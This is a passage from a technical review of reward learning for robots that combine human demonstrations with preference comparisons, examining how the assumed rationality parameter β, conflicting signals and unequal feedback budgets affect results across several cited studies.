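Three propositions in the paper are meant to explain this asymmetry. By Proposition 3, if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, B is worth 0.2 less than C under w3, so the probability of demonstrating B is at most e^(−0.2β), which is 0.67 for β = 2, 0.14 for β = 10 and 0.002 for β = 30. By Proposition 2, a higher assumed β also makes the learner more confident. After the demonstration of B, the robot's uncertainty is 1.56 bits with β = 2 and 0.91 bits with β = 10, but its belief with β = 10 is further from the truth.

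Underestimating β can lead the learner to the wrong reward even when the person never makes mistakes. According to Proposition 1, the true reward has the highest likelihood in this case whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is false in general. Suppose the true direction of w is 60°, so B is the best trajectory and the person always demonstrates it. With an assumed β of 2, the probability of B is 0.52 under the true weights but 0.54 at 45°, so the learner favours 45° however many demonstrations it receives.

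This error doesn't affect the choice between A, B and C, because B is best at both angles. It could matter in another environment, where the exact trade-off between speed and clearance decides between new options. In the simulations, too, underestimating β left regret about the same but increased the error in the weights. Erring on the low side, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, is still good advice, despite this loss of accuracy.

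### When are comparisons more informative than demonstrations?

β also determines which signal the robot should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the information gain of the best available query of each type, using the same β for all types. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were very noisy.

The three-trajectory example shows the same reversal. These are the gains before the robot has any feedback:

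| β for both signals | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 10 | 1.14 bits | 0.67 bits |

A noisy person often demonstrates the compromise B whatever their weights are, so the robot learns little from the demonstration. Asking the person to choose between only A and C removes the compromise, so their answer indicates which feature they value more. A reliable person demonstrates B mainly when they value both features, so including B as an option is useful.

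The paper's appendix shows an effect in the other direction for a larger version of this example. When the person might care about any of many different things, a comparison can test only one of them, often one the person doesn't care about, while a demonstrator can choose among all of them.

### Choosing queries and interpreting them

A robot that learns actively uses β both to choose its queries and to interpret the responses. Ghosal and colleagues separated these roles by testing four versions of the robot, with either the correct or a default β in each role.

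In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct β mattered most when choosing queries, because the robot needed it to select comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default β gave them too little weight, which does little harm.

In another test, the true β values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. Demonstrations were now the most reliable type of feedback, and the robot mostly requested them even with the default. The correct β mattered more for interpreting the feedback, because the default gave the demonstrations far too much weight. When comparisons were the most reliable type and the default overestimated every β, the correct β mattered both for choosing which feedback to request and for interpreting it.

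The researchers then tried calibration on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The rewards stayed on screen throughout. To make demonstrating difficult, the researchers had the agent move six steps per second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. For each reward, the learner estimated β from the participant's feedback on the other four.

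Using the estimated β values instead of a β of 1 significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and learning in which the robot could choose between the two feedback types (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The tests treat 35 trials as independent, although only seven people produced them. The researchers also assigned the rewards that participants pursued, so the study measures errors in pursuing a known goal, not uncertainty about what one wants.

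### Should the robot still start with a demonstration?

Ghosal and colleagues present their results as evidence against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons. They object that a robot might do better to skip the demonstration and use the person's time for more comparisons. It probably would if β is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Their objection doesn't contradict the order theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, which is about which signal should come first if the robot will collect both.

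The theorem also measures information under the robot's own model of the person. When that model has the wrong β, a demonstration can seem informative and still make the robot's estimate of the reward worse. The over-trusting robot in the example gained 0.67 bits from the demonstration of B, all of it in favour of the wrong weights. Something similar may have happened on the Fetch arm, where Palan and colleagues found that three demonstrations were worse than one.

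### Can the learner estimate β without calibration?

Calibration is awkward outside the laboratory because it requires people to pursue a goal that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues mention the alternative of estimating β together with the reward.

Learning β takes varied data. Suppose the robot in the example considers β = 2 and β = 10 equally likely for demonstrations. After the demonstration of B and the answer C, the probabilities are 51% and 49%, so the robot has learned almost nothing about β. If the person tries again and produces C, the probability of β = 2 rises to 71%, because differences between attempts suggest that the person is noisy.

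*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this approach with neural networks. It learns one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, and the training objective adds up the log-likelihoods, so nobody has to choose loss weights. The designer still has to choose each likelihood's noise parameters, such as β. The paper notes that the method could infer these parameters, but they stay fixed in its tests of wrong values.

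Those tests, all with simulated feedback, show how much the choice matters. In three gridworlds, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The researchers then made one type of feedback almost random without adjusting the learner's assumed β. The true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, where the learner assumed 10, and 0.01 for comparisons, where it assumed 5. The table shows how much of its normal score the combined learner kept, averaged over ten runs.

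| Gridworld | Nearly random comparisons | Nearly random demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 90% | 38% |
| Sparse reward | 90% | 50% |
| Trap | 96% | 77% |

The other feedback compensated for 64 bad comparisons but not for one bad demonstration. In the cliff world, the bad demonstration lowered the score from 100 to 38, while learners with two other types of feedback and no demonstration scored between 72 and 92. A demonstration that the learner weights too heavily can therefore be worse than none. One likely reason is that the demonstration likelihood has a factor for every step, so the learner treats a random walk as a long series of deliberate choices. The standard errors for the last column are 9 to 17 points, so the percentages are rough.

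### Mistakes that all point the same way

Lowering β helps when mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out as data accumulate, while systematic ones don't. Suppose the clumsy person in the example produces B every time. If the researchers calibrated this person on w3, they would estimate β at about 1.4. With that value, ten demonstrations would still make w2 almost ten times as likely as w3.

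Estimating β from the demonstrations themselves would be worse, because it would give more weight to a consistent mistake than to an occasional one. Ten identical demonstrations look like the work of a very reliable person with weights w2, and they make β = 10 more than 300 times as likely as β = 2.

A better correction is to remove the paths the person cannot demonstrate from the choice set. If the robot knows that the person cannot steer it along C, it can treat the demonstration as a choice between A and B only. The demonstration then shows that the person cares about clearance, but not how much. Even with β = 10, the belief after the person answers that they prefer C to A is 0.63 for w3 and 0.36 for w2, and repeated demonstrations of B no longer favour w2. However, someone has to tell the robot what the person cannot do.

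Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can replace an accurate model of several known biases. Fitting β reduced regret for simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and for those who focused on the most intense moments, but not for those who were too optimistic about chance outcomes. For one demonstrator with the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases.

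Some biases affect only one of the two signals. A person who misjudges how the robot responds to the controls will plan bad demonstrations, but can still compare two finished trajectories correctly. Simulated feedback often omits such biases. For example, Metz and colleagues simulate poor demonstrations by adding random jitter to the recorded states and actions, which doesn't reproduce a consistent bias because the jitter has no preferred direction.

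### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

A demonstration can also be skilful and still show something the person does not want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulator through various traffic situations. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

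To compare the styles, the researchers combined measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through turns into a defensiveness score. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.01). On each task, between 80% and 93% of them gave their top rating to the style they considered most like their own, but about half were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own correlated more strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86) than with that of their actual style (0.40).

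A simple correction, such as making the learned driver a little more cautious, would not always work. The difference between how participants drove and the driving they preferred was significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, changing lanes behind a slowing car, several participants had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred that car. As a result, the average choice on that task was more aggressive than the participants' own driving.

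The study had few participants, most of them under 25 years old, and the simulator did not reproduce the feeling of motion. The main test also counted each participant's choices on the four tasks as separate observations. Still, the result is a problem for any learner that treats demonstrations and preferences as noisy evidence of one reward. If a driver tailgates in every demonstration but asks for more distance in every comparison, the disagreement is systematic, and more data of both kinds would make it clearer without resolving it.

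### Indifference or inattention?

Demonstrations can also mislead about one feature while being reliable about the rest. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, an ordinary learner infers that the distance does not matter, even though the person may just have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the model, a weight near zero and a β near zero for that feature produce the same data.

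Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the variation to find features that need checking. Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares this with simulated behaviour in which an agent either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When fitting the reward, it uses a low β for those features in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. The user doesn't have to calibrate anything, but the researchers chose both values using simulated feedback.

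A user study tested the request on 12 people with a physical robot arm. Participants knew all four goals of the task, and each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its current behaviour. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature, which it would not always do in practice. Still, more demonstrations helped only when people knew what to pay attention to.

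In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to decide which evidence from the demonstrations to discard before the robot asks for comparisons. This leaves the robot most uncertain about the neglected features, so its questions focus on them. The robot also tells the person to focus on those features. In a user study, both the corrected belief and these instructions significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

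This diagnosis depends on variation, so it cannot detect a consistent bias. If a driver always follows too closely, their following distance has low variance, and the robot would classify it as a well-demonstrated feature.

### What if no reward fits both signals?

When the signals contradict each other, Bayes' rule can give an answer that neither supports. Suppose the person in the three-trajectory example demonstrates A, the fast trajectory that grazes the obstacle, but then says that C is better than A. With β = 10 for both signals, the robot's belief in w2 rises to 99%, even though this combination of feedback has a probability of only 0.7% under w2. Each of the other two candidates makes one piece of feedback likely but the other almost impossible, so the combination is even less probable under them. With infinite β, the noise-free case that Larian and colleagues analyse, no reward would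 be feasible.

The robot could detect the problem before it updates its belief. After the demonstration of A, it gives the answer C a probability of 0.8%. One such unlikely answer may be a slip, but a series of them suggests the model of the person is wrong. Merker and colleagues cite earlier methods that similarly flag feedback that none of the robot's candidate rewards can explain.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, address what a robot should believe once it knows there is a conflict. They argue that it should become less certain, because at least one source must be misleading and it may not know which. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with two finished reward functions, which could come from demonstrations and from preferences. It combines them as follows:

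1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. A share b comes from an agent that pursues one reward, and the rest comes from an agent that pursues the other.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set with maximum causal entropy IRL.

Repeating these steps gives many rewards, which together form the new belief. IRL matches average feature totals, so an agent that follows any of these rewards has feature totals between those of the two original agents. If the true reward is linear in the features, such an agent never earns less true reward than the worse of the two original agents. If both original rewards lead to the same behaviour on some feature, all the combined rewards do too.

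The guarantee is no better than the worst case from picking one of the two rewards at random, and it doesn't help if both are bad. It also applies only to the environment in which the method ran the simulations.

An example from the paper shows why that restriction matters. An assistant must book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 and a one-hour flight for $9. Her statement implies a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past choices imply the reverse. Averaging the two gives −5 for each, so the assistant confidently books the $2 flight.

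MIRD would simulate a mixture of $9 and $1 flights, with almost none of the two in between. But a linear reward can rank both extreme flights above both middle ones only if it treats higher prices and longer flights as good, so an evenly mixed set would lead to such a reward. The guarantee still holds among these four flights, but if an airline then offered a nine-hour flight for $9, the assistant would book it.

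A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes the two sources feature by feature, so it includes a reward of −1 per dollar and −1 per hour, which favours the $2 flight. The extra mixing makes MIRD-IF more likely to cover the true reward, but it gives less guidance on how to act. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two versions in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The robot's planner avoided irreversible steps that might rule out something valuable. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which both cake and toast require, whereas with MIRD-IF it left the flour alone in case the person wanted pasta.

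Both versions need known dynamics, a linear reward and few enough states to list, and they run a complete IRL procedure for every reward they sample. The researchers tested them only in this kitchen, with two reward functions that they had specified by hand or learned from the state of the room rather than from preferences.

Another option is to keep the rewards separate. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each of two simulated teachers who disagree about how to weigh two objectives. On a running robot, the method kept more than 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards, even when each teacher put 90% of the weight on a different objective. Separate models suit two people who can each have their own version of the behaviour, but they don't settle a conflict between one passenger's driving and answers, because the car still has to drive in one way.

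## How large are the gains on robot and control tasks?

The measured gain from combining demonstrations and preferences depends on how an experiment counts feedback and which baseline it uses. Most experiments count the number of demonstrations and comparisons rather than the time people spend providing them. At the rates that Ibarz and colleagues report for Montezuma's Revenge, recording one demonstration takes as long as answering about 50 comparisons. An experiment that counts one demonstration and one comparison as equal amounts of feedback therefore favours demonstrations.

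The baselines should include the same algorithm trained on demonstrations alone and on preferences alone. Otherwise a combined method may win because it has a better network or planner, not because it uses both. Some feedback should come from real people, since simulated people usually make only the mistakes that the learner's model of human feedback allows for. The test should also use a layout absent from training, because a wrong reward can still produce good behaviour where the learner collected its feedback. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

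### Turning demonstrations and corrections into comparisons

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey teach robot arms with demonstrations, corrections, and preferences. A person gives a demonstration by guiding the arm by hand through the whole task, and a correction by pushing the arm while it is moving to change part of its path. The method turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry loss covers all three kinds of feedback.

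Where D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy, Mehta and Losey bend the recorded path itself:

$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi + M\lambda$$

Here λ is a list of random pushes, one for each time step, and the matrix M spreads each push over the neighbouring steps so that the path stays smooth. For example, on a path with three waypoints, a push of 1 on the middle waypoint moves the waypoints by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. The reward model then learns to score the demonstration higher than its bent copies. The loss averages over the copies, so generating more of them does not give the demonstration more weight.

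For a correction, the corrected piece of the path should score higher than both the piece the robot had planned and bent copies of itself. For a preference, the method compares only the two trajectories the person saw, because the preferred one may still be poor and a bent copy of it could be better.

The same problem can affect demonstrations. Suppose a person guides the arm slightly too close to a laptop. About half of the small deformations of that path move it farther from the laptop and so improve on the demonstration, yet the loss labels them all as worse. Mehta and Losey avoid this by assuming that demonstrations are nearly optimal.

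The reward model is a set of three neural networks that need no list of features. If the robot asks questions, it picks those with the highest information gain, using the disagreement between the networks to measure its uncertainty. An optimiser then computes the path with the highest predicted reward, given the arm's start position and, if known, its goal. This avoids reinforcement learning, which would require the arm to practise by trial and error next to a person.

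### When the robot lacks a feature

Mehta and Losey compared their method with DemPref using 100 simulated teachers and a seven-jointed Franka arm. The teachers placed different weights on the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. The robot received one demonstration and then ten answers to preference questions.

DemPref, a Bayesian learner, had lower regret than the neural networks when it was given all three features. When the researchers removed one, its regret rose with more answers because it treated every answer as evidence about the remaining two. The neural networks, which were never given any features, then did significantly better (p < 0.001).

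The ten answers also significantly reduced the new method's regret compared with using the demonstration alone (p < 0.001). But this compares 11 interactions with one, so it does not show that ten answers are better than more demonstrations. Choosing the questions by information gain gave lower average regret than choosing them at random, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.093).

A second simulation compared the new method with two feature-based baselines on three tasks with a different arm. It used one demonstration and 19 corrections, with ten simulated teachers. When the baselines were given every feature, the new method did no better than either on one task and worse than at least one of them on the other two. It had lower regret than the baselines on all three tasks when they were given none of the features.

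### Fifteen people and six interactions

In the user study, 15 people taught a Franka arm without any predefined features. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the user, and five to scoop with a cup and then pour. Each person used four methods in varying order, with six interactions for each:

| Method | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 6 demonstrations |
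| Adversarial IRL | 6 demonstrations |
| Method of Ibarz and colleagues | 2 demonstrations, 4 preferences |
| Mehta and Losey | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 preferences |

Mehta and Losey's method had the lowest average regret on every task. It was significantly better than cloning on the table and pouring tasks, and significantly better than the Atari method on the distance task. Its advantage over adversarial IRL was not significant (p = 0.084). Participants rated it the best learner of the four (p < 0.001) and preferred using it over adversarial IRL and the Atari method (p < 0.01).

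Six interactions do not always take the same amount of work, because a correction covers only part of a movement and a preference requires only watching. Teaching took about ten minutes with the new method and with cloning, but more than 15 with the other two methods, which had to train a policy. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings.

A bigger problem is that the methods differ in much more than their feedback. The new method also has its own reward model and computes its path with an optimiser, while two of the baselines had to learn a policy by reinforcement learning in very little time. The study did not test the new method with six demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from combining signals.

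### Six feedback types on control tasks

Metz and colleagues compared more types of feedback, all synthetic, on ten simulated tasks. Six were locomotion tasks such as HalfCheetah, one was a manipulation task and three were driving tasks. For each task, they trained expert policies, saved copies at 20 points during training, and cut the copies' behaviour into segments of up to 50 steps. A program then generated 10,000 items of each type of feedback.

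| Type | How the program generates it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts the segments' rewards into ten bands of equal width | To predict the rating |
| Comparison | Compares two segments' rewards, leaving out near-ties | To rank the better segment higher |
| Demonstration | Returns to a segment's first state, runs several experts and keeps the best run | To rank the expert above random behaviour |
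| Correction | Pairs that expert run with the original segment, if the expert did better | To rank the expert above the original |
| Description | Groups similar state-action pairs and reports each group's average reward | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | Compares two groups' average rewards | To rank the better group higher |

The two descriptive feedback types generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best on Swimmer. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. But the ranking depends heavily on how the feedback was simulated. The simulated descriptions give the learner the average true reward in each of 10,000 regions, which no person could supply.

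The study also shows why experiments should test agents' behaviour as well as the accuracy of the learned reward. On Humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward, yet agents trained on them performed almost as well as the experts. On Ant, the correlation was high, but the agents did worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

Metz and colleagues trained one reward model on each of the six feedback types and averaged their predictions. A second version gave more weight to models with more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single type on HalfCheetah but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d. This is a weak result for mixing, because the combination used six times as much feedback as any single model.

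A preliminary test on HalfCheetah gave a more favourable result. Combining any two feedback types other than corrections, including demonstrations with comparisons, worked better than using either type alone. Adding corrections, the weakest type here, lowered performance.

However, averaging several networks can help even when they all learn from the same type of feedback. In the same test, using an ensemble instead of a single network allowed an agent trained on comparisons alone to match one trained on the true reward. So some of the gain from pairing feedback types may have come from averaging more networks. A fairer test would have compared each pair with an ensemble of the same size, trained on twice as much feedback of one type.

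### Generating dangerous traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts AILP, the adversarial imitation method of Taranovic and colleagues, to simulate traffic. It uses demonstrations and preferences to train a program that generates the movements of other vehicles. A simulated car then learns to drive in this traffic, which should be realistic but difficult.

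AILP-Traj, the adapted version, treats a vehicle's complete future path as one action. The demonstrations are recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The preferences come from a simulation, where the preferred of two futures is the one that gives the car less reward. The two signals conflict by design, because recorded traffic is mostly safe while the preferences favour dangerous futures.

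The study compared five ways of producing the training traffic. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the crash rate is the share of drives that ended in a collision.

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Reward | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 34.4% | 42.66 | 67.2% |
| Difficult futures from a fixed generator | 31.4% | 44.35 | 69.0% |
| Generator trained once on fixed preferences | 37.8% | 43.14 | 71.8% |
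| AILP-Traj, demonstrations and preferences | 29.1% | 45.47 | 70.7% |
| ADV-0, new preferences throughout training | 25.5% | 48.58 | 74.3% |

AILP-Traj lowered the crash rate by 5.3 percentage points compared with recorded traffic, while ADV-0, the study's own method, lowered it by 8.9. ADV-0 starts from a generator already trained on recorded traffic, and a penalty keeps it close to that starting point, but it has no separate loss for demonstrations. AILP-Traj has the same penalty and an additional loss for imitating recorded traffic, but the additional loss did not give it an advantage.

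This does not show that the additional loss caused the worse result. The two methods also train their generators differently, and treating a whole path as one action removes the step-by-step detail that the original AILP uses. The 3.6-point difference in crash rate is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across ADV-0's runs, which is about 3 points.

How fresh the preferences are seems to matter more. The fixed preferences reflected the weaknesses of the car's initial policy, and training on them gave a higher crash rate than training on recorded traffic alone. The study's main evaluation is also stricter than most, since it tests each policy on 100 held-out scenarios with five kinds of traffic.

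### Adding preferences to demonstrations on a physical arm

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 38 percentage points on a physical robot. Its method, FPL, starts from recorded demonstrations that vary in quality and strategy. People then compare pairs of complete trajectories by naming the qualities that matter and choosing a winner for each, rather than judging which trajectory is better overall. For example, when a robot serves toast, one trajectory might be more hygienic because the robot uses the spatula, while in the other it avoids dropping the toast.

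A single reward model takes a trajectory and the name of a quality, such as "speed", and outputs a score. FPL then trains a policy to imitate all the recorded behaviour, labelled with these scores. When the robot performs the task, the user requests high scores and the policy produces the behaviour it associates with them. New attempts are added to the dataset, people compare them, and the cycle repeats.

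The four physical tasks were putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, and setting a table. FPL's success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method. With 20 attempts per method, the standard error of a difference in success rates is at most about 16 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Two simulated tasks show more clearly where the gain comes from. In one, the robot had to put two objects into the correct containers in the right order. In the other, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg as quickly as possible, although every fast demonstration used the left-hand peg.

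| Method | Objects: success rate | Nut: throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 4% | 0.71 |
| Cloning the demonstrations and successful attempts | 9% | 0.71 |
| Advantage conditioning | 17% | 0.75 |
| FPL's reward model with weighted regression | 18% | 0.83 |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 73% | 0.67 |
| Overall preferences, same number of comparisons | 79% | 0.73 |
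| FPL | 84% | 1.19 |

Advantage conditioning follows Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, a vision-language-action policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It learns from labels that record whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took. Few attempts succeeded in the object task, so these labels carried little information.

Adding preferences raised success in the object task from 4% to at least 73%, whether people judged overall quality or separate qualities. FPL's further gain of 5 to 11 points is within or close to the margin of error. In the nut task, only preferences about separate qualities improved on cloning, because the policy could combine "right-hand peg" with "fast" even though no demonstration had shown both.

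The preferences explain only part of the gain on the object task. Weighted regression used FPL's reward model but averaged the qualities into one number and imitated high-scoring behaviour more strongly. It succeeded only 18% of the time, so how the policy used the reward mattered at least as much as the reward itself. Cloning also could not learn from new attempts.

Torne and colleagues come closer than most to comparing equal amounts of human time. In the toast task, people compared 295 pairs, making about 1,477 separate judgements, five per pair. Each judgement took roughly 50% less time than an overall preference because the person had already watched the videos. If that is right, the judgements took as long as about 740 overall preferences would. An equal-time baseline would therefore fall between the two budgets for overall preferences in the simulations, and FPL had a higher average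 than the baseline at either budget.

Other recent methods use preferences to fine-tune diffusion policies, which generate a movement by refining random noise in steps. *FDPP* (2025) learns a reward from the preferences and then applies reinforcement learning, so the new behaviour can depart from the original task objective. *RoDiF* (2026) updates the policy directly and treats each preference label conservatively in case it is wrong. It still performed well on simulated manipulation benchmarks when 30% of the labels were corrupted.

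### The results side by side

Each gain in the next table is measured against the baseline in its row. "Synthetic" means that a program generated the feedback.

| Study | Task | Feedback | Amounts | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | Driver, Lunar Lander, simulated Fetch arm | Synthetic | 1 demonstration, 10 answers | Preferences alone | Saves 10 to 25 answers |
| Palan and colleagues | Physical Fetch arm | 15 people | 1 demonstration, 15 answers | 5 demonstrations | More people preferred the result |
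| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 Atari games | Mostly synthetic | 3 to 9 demonstrations, up to 6,800 answers | Preferences alone | Large in 4 games, negative in 1 or 2 |
| Macuglia and colleagues | 2 small worlds, 2 simulated robots | Synthetic | 2 to 30 demonstrations, repeated comparisons | Cloning; online preference learner | Lower regret on all 4 |
| Brown, Goo and colleagues | 8 Atari games | Synthetic | 12 ranked demonstrations | Best demonstration | Higher score in 7 |
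| Brown, Ek and Mullins | 4 control tasks | Synthetic | Half demonstrations, half preferences | Each signal alone, same total | Large over preferences on 1 task; none clear over demonstrations |
| Li and colleagues | 3 simulated robots | Synthetic | 10,000 demonstrations, 20,000 preferences | Cloning, then RLHF | Higher score on all 3 |
| Gao and colleagues | 8 manipulation tasks | Synthetic | 1 demonstration, 100 or 200 answers | Preferences alone | +17 or +26 points; −1 to −15 with sequential training |
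| Merker and colleagues | Robot arm carrying coffee | Synthetic | Demonstrations, 5 answers | Same data, all evidence kept | +13% true reward |
| Baur and colleagues | Cliff gridworld | Synthetic | 1 nearly random demonstration, 64 comparisons, other feedback | Two other types, no demonstration | −34 to −54 points |
| Mehta and Losey | Franka arm | Synthetic | 1 demonstration, 10 answers | 1 demonstration | Lower regret |
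| Mehta and Losey | Franka arm | 15 people | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 answers | Cloning 6 demonstrations | Lower regret on 2 of 3 tasks |
| Metz and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Synthetic | 10,000 items of each of 6 types | Best single type | None on HalfCheetah, negative on Walker2d |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | Driving in generated traffic | Recorded traffic, synthetic preferences | 400 training scenarios | ADV-0 | Crash rate 3.6 points higher |
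| Torne and colleagues | 4 tasks on a physical arm | People | Demonstrations; 295 compared pairs for toast | Next-best method | +38 points |

Adding demonstrations to preferences helps most when an agent without demonstrations rarely does anything worth comparing. This was true in Cliff Walking and the hard-to-explore Atari games, but not in Pong.

Adding preferences to demonstrations helps most when the demonstrations are poor or uneven, as in the object task, where cloning them succeeded 4% of the time. It made no clear difference in the LEOPARD experiments, where the demonstrators were strong.

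Combining signals can also lower performance, usually because the learner relies too much on one of them. This happened with the weak player in Enduro and the nearly random demonstration in the cliff gridworld.

### Could unequal budgets explain the gains?

In most comparisons with preferences alone, the combined learner gets the same number of answers plus demonstrations, so it receives more feedback in total. The larger amount of feedback probably does not explain the largest gains. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations did better than agents trained on preferences alone, even with a sixth of the answers. In the manipulation tasks of Gao and colleagues, doubling the answers did not improve learning from preferences alone, so using the demonstrator's time to collect more answers would probably not have matched the combined learner's results.

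Unequal budgets are a more serious problem in Mehta and Losey's simulation, which compares 11 interactions with one. Even Brown, Ek and Mullins, who held the total amount of feedback fixed, did not measure how long a person would take to provide it.

Weak or handicapped baselines inflate other gains, including LEOPARD's over sequential training, AIHF's over RLHF, and BRIDGE's over the online preference learner. These results show that the new methods beat particular competitors, but they are weaker evidence of the value of a second signal.

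The human studies by Palan and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues, and Mehta and Losey leave the same question open because none had a group that only answered questions. A direct test, at the rate measured for Montezuma's Revenge, would have one group record five demonstrations and another answer 250 more questions.
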